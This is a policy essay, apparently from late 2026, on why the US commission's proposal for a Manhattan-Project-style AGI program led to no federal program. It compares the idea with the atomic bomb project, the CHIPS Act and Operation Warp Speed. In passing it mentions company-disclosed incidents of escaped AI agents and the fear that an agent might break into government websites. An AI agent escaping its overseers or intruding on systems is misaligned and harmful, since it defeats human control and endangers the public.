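Other writers accepted the comparison but thought the commission had drawn the wrong lessons from it. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons were talent and steady research funding, and that China was now following them more faithfully than the United States. Many of the leading scientists at Los Alamos were refugees from Europe. For the American government, following these lessons would mean recruiting foreign researchers and funding university science every year, but the commission's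 four elements include neither. This reading is reasonable, although steady funding describes the physics of the 1930s better than the crash program that followed.

### Other roles for the state

Hardly any of these critics wanted Washington to stay out of AI altogether. In May 2023, before the commission used the phrase, the economist Samuel Hammond called in *Politico* for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Under his plan, the government would bring the leading companies together and build its own highly secure data centers for dangerous research. The government would own a good deal, but the aim was to keep powerful AI under control.

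The Institute for Progress (IFP), which had assessed the Genesis Mission, published a more modest and much more detailed plan in 2026. The plan responded to an open letter from that July, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI research. The signers feared that AI systems would soon do nearly all the work of designing better AI systems. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had estimated that this could happen by 2028.

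The letter didn't explain what pacing would involve, so the institute proposed a definition. Officials would set thresholds in advance, based on which kinds of automated research were likely to be seriously dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it reasons to move computers and staff to something else, such as safety research or selling the models it already had. Under this arrangement, AI might still improve faster than it does today.

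The institute made 23 recommendations to prepare for it. It said Congress should give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year, less than a thousandth of the annual cost of a program on the Manhattan Project's scale. It also said companies should be required to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and that government and industry should build a data center that inspectors could fully verify, so that a future agreement with China would be enforceable. Several recommendations would help the companies compete by increasing the electricity supply, speeding up construction and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. The institute argued that a longer American lead would leave more time to manage the risks. Aschenbrenner had used the same argument to support a national project, which the institute did not recommend.

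Chan suggested that Congress help with things private companies had little reason to provide. He mentioned incentives for American companies to release open models, computing power for university researchers, and a simpler process for connecting power plants and data centers to the grid. Chan was skeptical that export controls could stop China for long, whereas the institute wanted to strengthen them.

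RAND's researchers concentrated on surviving the transition to AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) considered an all-out race a serious danger to American security. They proposed making the country's AI industry more resilient to attack so that neither side would see much point in striking first. Mazarr proposed a similar plan that included a formal promise not to attack Chinese AI projects and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He wanted the government to disperse data centers, protect them and keep spare capacity. These measures could cost a great deal of public money, but they would not require the government to build AGI.

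An international project is the most ambitious alternative. In a podcast published by Forethought, Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse considered a coalition led by the United States and modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members invested in the system and shared its use, and the United States held the largest stake at first. Under this model, AGI would be a commercial utility partly owned by several governments. Countries that might otherwise fear an American monopoly would own a share, but China would probably not be reassured if it were left out.

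### What the companies asked for

The companies that would have received the contracts the commission recommended were asking Washington for other things. A week before the commission's report, OpenAI proposed special economic zones where states and the federal government would approve data centers quickly. It also suggested using the Navy's experience with small nuclear reactors to power the data centers.

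The White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, and most of the leading developers replied. OpenAI wanted protection from state AI laws, the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and export rules that would spread American AI abroad. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, tighter controls on chip exports, and government testing of models for national security risks. Google also wanted more energy and favorable copyright rules, but it warned that export controls were overburdening American cloud companies. All three encouraged agencies to use more AI, which would mean more federal contracts.

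These requests overlap only slightly with the commission's four elements, and none included a program to acquire AGI. New power plants would ease the shortages that a DX rating addresses, and government customers would bring in money. Web searches up to early December 2026 found no endorsement of the commission's recommendation by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The searches did not cover every lobbying disclosure or private meeting, so a company may have supported it quietly.

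OpenAI came closest to supporting such a project in the autumn of 2025. In October it asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. In November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the loans behind its data centers, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees. He added that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, and that a national reserve of computing power was a good idea. A federally owned reserve could have been the foundation of an AGI program, but Altman did not say what the government would use it for.

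Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared some of the commission's views on China. In an October 2024 essay, he had called for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI and use it to get other countries to accept its terms. He proposed to achieve this through chip controls and faster development by private companies.

In September 2026, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems. Lau and colleagues report that Altman matched the commitment the same day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but promised nothing comparable. OpenAI began a training pause on September 25 and announced three days later that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

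The change was real, but parts of the new position predated it. Anthropic had asked for government testing in 2025, and its support for chip controls fits with slowing down, since American companies can wait longer if China is further behind. Commercial motives may also have played a part, since after the incidents with escaped agents a voluntary slowdown might prevent a compulsory one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been moving the other way, praising in August "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues quote him.

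A company that slows down alone gives its competitors a chance to catch up. In September, two of the four most prominent leaders agreed with the idea of slowing down but made no matching commitment. A single national project would have removed that problem within the United States. None of the four leaders proposed one, and the accord that companies signed at the White House at the end of the month left each company in charge of its own models.

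## Why no program followed and what that says about the threshold

By early December 2026, searches of the public record had found no program to acquire AGI and no funding for one. At least seven explanations are plausible, and several may be true at once, but they should have left different evidence.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Private investment made public money seem unnecessary | Officials leave AI to companies but pay for technologies that investors avoid |
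| No event showed the United States behind | A Chinese success that falls short of a lead brings only a limited response |
| Officials doubted AGI, or thought it was far off | Interest in a program grows as the doubts fade |
| The administration preferred deregulation | Officials also avoid subsidies and ownership in other industries |
| The proposal had no price, sponsor or lead agency | Congress funds similar proposals that have them |
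| Concern about safety weighed against it | Opponents cite safety from the beginning |
| The work exists in secret | Large unexplained purchases, or researchers who drop out of sight |

### Where investors would and would not pay

People who thought a federal program unnecessary usually pointed to private investment. Jordan Schneider did so when Michael Kuiken reminded him of the 2024 recommendation, and Zach Nunn made much the same point in Congress. That argument is also convenient for anyone who doesn't want to fund a program, so a better test is what the Trump administration did in industries that investors avoided.

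It spent heavily in some of them. Leland Miller told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon had begun taking stakes in critical minerals producers and guaranteeing them minimum prices, because China's subsidies and cheap labor had driven competitors out. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass rare earth mine in California. It guaranteed a price for the company's main product for ten years and promised ten years of buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory. The Congressional Research Service lists similar deals with other minerals companies.

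These deals make deregulation a poor explanation. Officials who objected on principle to state involvement in business would not have bought a stake in a mine, or demanded a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the government influence major company decisions. Kuiken's plan also required little regulation, since it would have paid AI companies through contracts. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios in February 2025 that the administration wanted to "unleash" those companies but was not "completely allergic to regulations". A preference for light rules helps explain why the September 2026 safety accord was voluntary, but not why the government wouldn't award the contracts Kuiken proposed.

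Trump had already run a crash program of this kind. In 2020 his first administration started Operation Warp Speed to get Covid-19 vaccines quickly. It committed more than $10 billion, ordered hundreds of millions of doses before regulators had approved any, and used priority ratings under the Defense Production Act to get supplies to manufacturers. Several companies competed and kept their products. Kuiken had something close to this in mind for AGI, so neither Trump's politics nor the law ruled out such a program.

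David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, gave a more specific reason in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing. Sacks replied on X that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major companies building frontier models and if one failed, others would replace it. His argument depends on there being plenty of private competitors.

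The investment was also politically useful. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump praised AI executives at the White House in September 2026 for a technology he expected to bring "unbelievable growth". They note that spending on data centers had already sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, although the buildings had provoked opposition from voters in both parties. Trump was getting the growth without a federal budget for it, so he had little reason to make the data centers a government project.

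Private investment would satisfy an official who wanted an American company to reach AGI first, but not one who wanted the government to own the system. If this explanation is right, most officials understood the race as one for an American company to win.

Funding for AI has not run out, so nobody knows what the government would do if it did. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and a few other companies closely involved in AI make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If their shares collapsed, Washington might end up owning data centers to limit a recession, regardless of its views on China.

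### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, nine weeks after the commission's report. A week later Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's "Sputnik moment", and Trump said it should be a "wake-up call", as CSET recorded in its newsletter.

The American response to Sputnik set a high standard. Within a year of the Soviet satellite's launch in October 1957, the United States had founded NASA and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Congress had passed a law to fund more teaching of science and languages. Washington founded no new institution after R1. Stargate was not a response to R1, because its partners announced it the day after R1 came out, six days before the market fell, and must have planned it earlier.

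Trump also called DeepSeek's methods good "because you don't have to spend as much money", according to Fortune (2025). That reasoning weakened the case for a crash program, since a giant federal budget is harder to justify if a small company can build a strong model cheaply. One could equally argue that cheap methods would achieve even more with a giant budget, and the American companies took that view.

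Four members of Congress put forward incentives or restrictions on China, but none proposed that the government build a model. Senator Mike Rounds thought the country was "on the right track" and wanted incentives to keep companies building at home, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. The leaders of the House China committee, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the national security adviser to consider controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on, and to stop shipments from reaching China through other countries (letter summarized in FGS Global, 2025). Josh Hawley went further with a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and restrict joint research. The Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) criticized the bill as a threat to open-source software.

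The chip controls did tighten, but not for long. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licenses to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Officials had been considering this since January, so DeepSeek probably contributed, though by April Trump was also in a tariff war with China. In July the administration reversed itself, and in August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By the end of the year Trump was prepared to allow sales of the much stronger H200.

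The debate over R1 had supplied arguments both for tightening chip export controls and for removing them. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that some leading American AI companies supported tighter controls after the release, but that DeepSeek's success might also help companies that wanted the controls removed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* describes the argument for removal, which was that if a Chinese company could do this well without the best American chips, the controls were useless or even counterproductive.

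The policy response to DeepSeek consisted of a short-lived export rule and two longer-lasting changes. Several states and federal agencies barred DeepSeek's products from their devices within weeks, and Congress later added a ban for the Pentagon to the defense policy law. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models, which had not been a priority for Washington before a Chinese open model became popular.

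R1 doesn't settle whether a Chinese surprise could prompt Washington to start a program, because it left the United States ahead. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, told the House Science Committee that his "worst fears" of an AI Sputnik moment had come true (Thierer (2025)). CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* rejects that label and calls R1 a new chapter in the race. CSIS has the better argument, since Sputnik put the Soviet Union first at something, while R1 came close to a model that OpenAI had already released. Americans learned that their lead was small, and the government behaved as though a small lead was enough. A real test would be a Chinese system that stayed clearly ahead of every American one for several months, and none had appeared by December 2026.

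### A commission that named its price

The AGI proposal came without a budget, a draft bill or an agency to run it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had supplied all three in its final report of March 2021. Congress set up the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The commission asked Congress to double federal spending on nonmilitary AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. It also assigned tasks to named agencies and drafted legislation.

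In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, endorsed the $32 billion figure along with Rounds, Martin Heinrich and the Indiana Republican Todd Young. Congress never provided anything close to it. In fiscal 2026, the target year, the Energy Department's entire Office of Science received about a quarter of that sum, and most of its work is unrelated to AI.

A better draft would have made the AGI proposal easier to introduce, but the earlier commission's experience suggests it would not have been enough. The comparison is imperfect because a race to AGI might have been easier to sell than research grants, which have no single product to show voters.

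Congress did pay for computer chips, which Schmidt's commission had also wanted the government to subsidize. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that work on what became the CHIPS and Science Act began in 2018 and 2019, "long before it was cool", and that industry at first resisted sharing information about its supply chains. In an early version, the Endless Frontier Act, Schumer and Young proposed investing $100 billion in innovation. Lawmakers authorized subsidies for chip factories in the defense policy law of January 2021 but didn't fund them until the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, whose funding included $39 billion for factories. The act also created a tax credit and authorized far more spending on science, but later Congresses appropriated much less for science than it allowed.

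Congress funded the chip factories but only authorized much of the research spending. Several things favored the factories. Companies knew how to build them and could quote a price. Taiwan, which is within reach of China's armed forces, made the great majority of the most advanced chips. The pandemic chip shortage had stopped car plants in many members' districts. Companies could also credibly threaten to build elsewhere. In June 2022, with the bill stalled, Intel postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for its Ohio factory.

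AI developers had no comparable threat to make in 2025, since they were already building data centers in Texas as fast as they could get electricity. This again supports private investment as an explanation for why no program followed. The chip shortage got the earlier bill moving, but it didn't determine what Congress funded. The car plants had mostly run short of older, cheaper chips, while much of the subsidy went to factories for advanced ones.

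### Doubt, safety and secrecy

Officials doubted AGI in August 2025, when Sacks and Sriram Krishnan played down the idea that it was close. A year later, they were treating American models as serious dangers to the country's networks, and the White House was advertising a race for super intelligence. If doubt had been the main obstacle, some official should have revived the commission's idea by then, but no public sign of that has turned up. This is weak evidence that something else was the main obstacle, because only a few months had passed, fear of a model that is good at hacking is different from belief in AGI, and Trump's renaming order makes it hard to know what officials mean by super intelligence.

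Safety concerns could have stopped a program in the autumn of 2026, when some members of Congress and company leaders wanted to slow down, but they explain little of why none began in the first eighteen months. In early 2025 the administration was dropping safety rules, and journalists asked Kuiken about loss of control more than lawmakers did. No one had introduced a bill for safety advocates to defeat, though their arguments may have discouraged a possible sponsor in private.

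Secret work is harder to assess. In the summer of 1942, an American who read every newspaper and public budget would have found no atomic bomb project. But Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime science, had left a clue by blocking the publication of articles on uranium. That year the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that his American colleagues had stopped publishing on the subject, and he wrote to Stalin about it.

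A halt in publishing wouldn't reveal a secret AI project, because the leading companies stopped publishing their best methods years ago for commercial reasons. Many researchers leaving for government jobs they wouldn't discuss would be stronger evidence, but a project that worked through contracts could leave them with their current employers. A secret program on the Manhattan Project's scale is very unlikely because of the money it would need. A small secret project is still possible, as is a secret plan for a large one, but the lack of traces isn't evidence for either.

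### From Einstein's letter to the Army

The atomic bomb program also began with an outside appeal that produced very little. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Energy Department's official history, gives the dates and sums.

| Date | Step | Money |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 1939 | Albert Einstein writes to President Franklin Roosevelt | None |
| October 21, 1939 | A new Advisory Committee on Uranium meets | None |
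| February 1940 | The government makes its first payment for uranium research | $6,000 |
| July 1941 | A British report concludes that a bomb is feasible | No new sum |
| November 1941 | American scientists estimate the cost of separating enough uranium | $50–100 million, estimated |
| December 18, 1941 | Ernest Lawrence gets money for one separation method, eleven days after Pearl Harbor | $400,000 |
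| June 17, 1942 | Roosevelt approves pilot plants and gives construction to the Army | $54 million for the Army's share of the 1943 budget |
| December 28, 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production | $500 million |

Before Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, scientists had approached the Army and Navy and received no money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Roosevelt, busy with the war in Europe, took more than two months to see Alexander Sachs, the economist who carried Einstein's letter. The president was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the funds, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next day (Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*). Roosevelt replied to Einstein that he had convened a board to "thoroughly investigate" the uranium question (Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*).

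The board's first $6,000, roughly $140,000 in today's money, helped Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard study chain reactions at Columbia University. Private foundations paid for most of the other work in 1939 and 1940. In 1939, Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb." Two National Academy of Sciences reviews in the spring and summer of 1941 disappointed Bush because the Academy could not promise a weapon in time for the war.

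Britain's MAUD Committee, a group of scientists studying whether a bomb was possible, changed Bush's mind. It calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it might be ready in two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. The president told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost, but to get permission before producing anything. American scientists then estimated that a bomb would need between two and 100 kilograms of uranium. The range was wide, but an airplane could carry even the largest amount, and the estimate was good enough for planning. Roosevelt gave his approval on January 19, 1942, six weeks after the country entered the war. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build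 the Bomb* describes how the main constraint had shifted from money to time by that spring.

By early December 2026, a little over two years had passed since the commission's report. The same interval after Einstein's letter ended in mid-August 1941, when Bush had had the MAUD report for about five weeks but hadn't yet taken it to Roosevelt. The country was at peace, and the government had committed itself only to research. Anyone judging Einstein's appeal then could reasonably have said it had failed. Two years without a program are therefore weak evidence that the commission's idea will never be adopted.

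There are two reasons to be cautious about this comparison. First, Einstein's letter led within six months to a committee with a budget for the problem itself, and each stage led to a bigger one. The nearest equivalent for AGI is the Pentagon steering committee, which Congress gave no money and which may not have met by the middle of 2026. Second, the bomb is a famous success. People have written to presidents about many wonder weapons, and most of those letters were filed and not acted on.

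### Four conditions for mobilization

The bomb and the chip factories suggest that a state is likely to mobilize for a technology when four conditions hold at once: its leaders believe a rival is ahead or soon will be, private firms will not fund the work themselves, someone can estimate a cost and a completion date from a feasible design, and a sponsor has the authority to commit money and people.

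| Condition | Atomic bomb, 1942 | Chip factories, 2022 | AGI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived rival lead | Yes, Germany | Partly: dependence on Taiwan and fear of China | No, though the American lead was small |
| Task that firms will not fund | Yes | Mostly, on American soil | No |
| Feasible design | Yes, with several possible methods | Yes, proven technology | Partly |
| Sponsor with authority | Roosevelt, advised by Bush | Schumer and Young | None in public |

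The first condition is about belief rather than proof, since Roosevelt's advisers didn't know how far behind Germany was. Kuiken had wanted to act without proof of a Chinese lead. Roosevelt did something similar in 1939, when he decided he couldn't risk Hitler alone having the bomb, but he committed only $6,000 at the time. The large sums came after the MAUD report and Pearl Harbor. Operation Warp Speed was a response to a virus, which suggests that any danger that leaves limited time to act may meet the condition.

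The second condition did not hold, because American companies were still funding AGI research in December 2026. This condition is the easiest to misread, because the government can step in even when companies are investing their own money, if they are moving too slowly for its purposes. Pfizer, for example, declined federal money to develop its Covid-19 vaccine but still signed a $1.95 billion advance order with Operation Warp Speed. Nobody in the Trump administration has publicly said that companies are developing AGI too slowly, and in September 2026 some people complained that the companies were going too fast.

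Feasibility is harder to judge. AI companies have a method that keeps producing stronger models, which is more than Bush had in 1941, and Berg and Ho could estimate how large a national training run might be. But nobody could say how large it would have to be to produce AGI as the commission defined it. A program can start without perfect knowledge. DuPont told General Groves in 1942 that it might mass-produce plutonium by 1945 at the earliest and that the odds were poor, and he hired the company anyway. Bush's committee couldn't choose among four ways of making bomb material, so it recommended pursuing all of them. But they all knew what a bomb was and would know when they had one, while a program manager for AGI would first have to decide what would count as AGI.

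Trump and Pete Hegseth had enough authority to start a program, but the idea's known backers, such as Kuiken and Jacob Helberg, did not. Bush had been in a much better position because he reported directly to the president. When he first proposed a national science organization in June 1940, Roosevelt agreed in under ten minutes.

These conditions come from the same few cases they explain, so it isn't surprising that they fit. They also don't show which missing condition mattered most for AGI. American companies stayed ahead and well funded throughout the two years, so the effects of having no Chinese lead and of having abundant private money can't be separated unless one changes without the other. Private money would be the better explanation if China took a clear lead while American investment held up, and Washington still left the race to companies. The lack of a Chinese lead would be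 the better explanation if investment collapsed while America stayed ahead, and Washington let the work stop. The lack of a sponsor may follow from both, because few politicians volunteer to spend public money on a race their country seems to be winning without it.

Miller said on ChinaTalk, in a discussion of rare earths, that "the U.S. government only reacts to crises". He thought that even a small crisis in rare earths had led officials to try new ways of paying for supplies. AGI had not yet caused the kind of crisis that federal money would solve.

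### When the breakthrough is American

The surprises that most alarmed the White House in 2026 came from American companies, and it responded each time with supervision. It asked for early access to new models in June, signed an accord with the companies in September and set up a task force in October. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump said he wanted about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise".

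Asking to see a company's system before release is a sensible reaction to a domestic breakthrough. Officials can make that request of a company in California at almost no cost, whereas a government that wants to match a foreign rival's dangerous system has to steal it or build its own. A domestic breakthrough also raises a different fear, that a company's agent will break into a government website, and a federal AGI would do nothing to stop that.

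Trump signed the early-access order three months before companies disclosed the incidents of escaped agents. Officials already wanted to examine AI systems more closely because the systems were becoming more capable. The escapes and the calls for a slowdown therefore don't explain this turn toward supervision well enough to replace a theory about breakthroughs.

Supervision can also turn into something closer to control. In 1919 General Electric was about to sell its best long-distance radio transmitters to a British-controlled company. The Navy persuaded General Electric to help found an American company instead, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA's charter limited foreign ownership, and an admiral attended its board meetings. The government didn't own RCA or pay for its research, but it could influence the company. That arrangement may be a likelier model for AI than Hanford, but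 the Navy wanted one strong radio company, whereas Sacks valued having five AI companies.

Close supervision could eventually create the conditions for a federal program. If it slowed American developers while Chinese ones kept going, the United States might lose its lead. If the companies stopped because they thought the next system too dangerous, private firms would no longer be willing to build AGI, even with plenty of money. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 was a small step in that direction. A government that still wanted AGI would then have officials who knew the models well from inspecting them, and a much stronger reason to start its own project. But the people who understood the technology best would have just told it that they were afraid to continue. Its decision would probably depend on whether it believed China would stop too.
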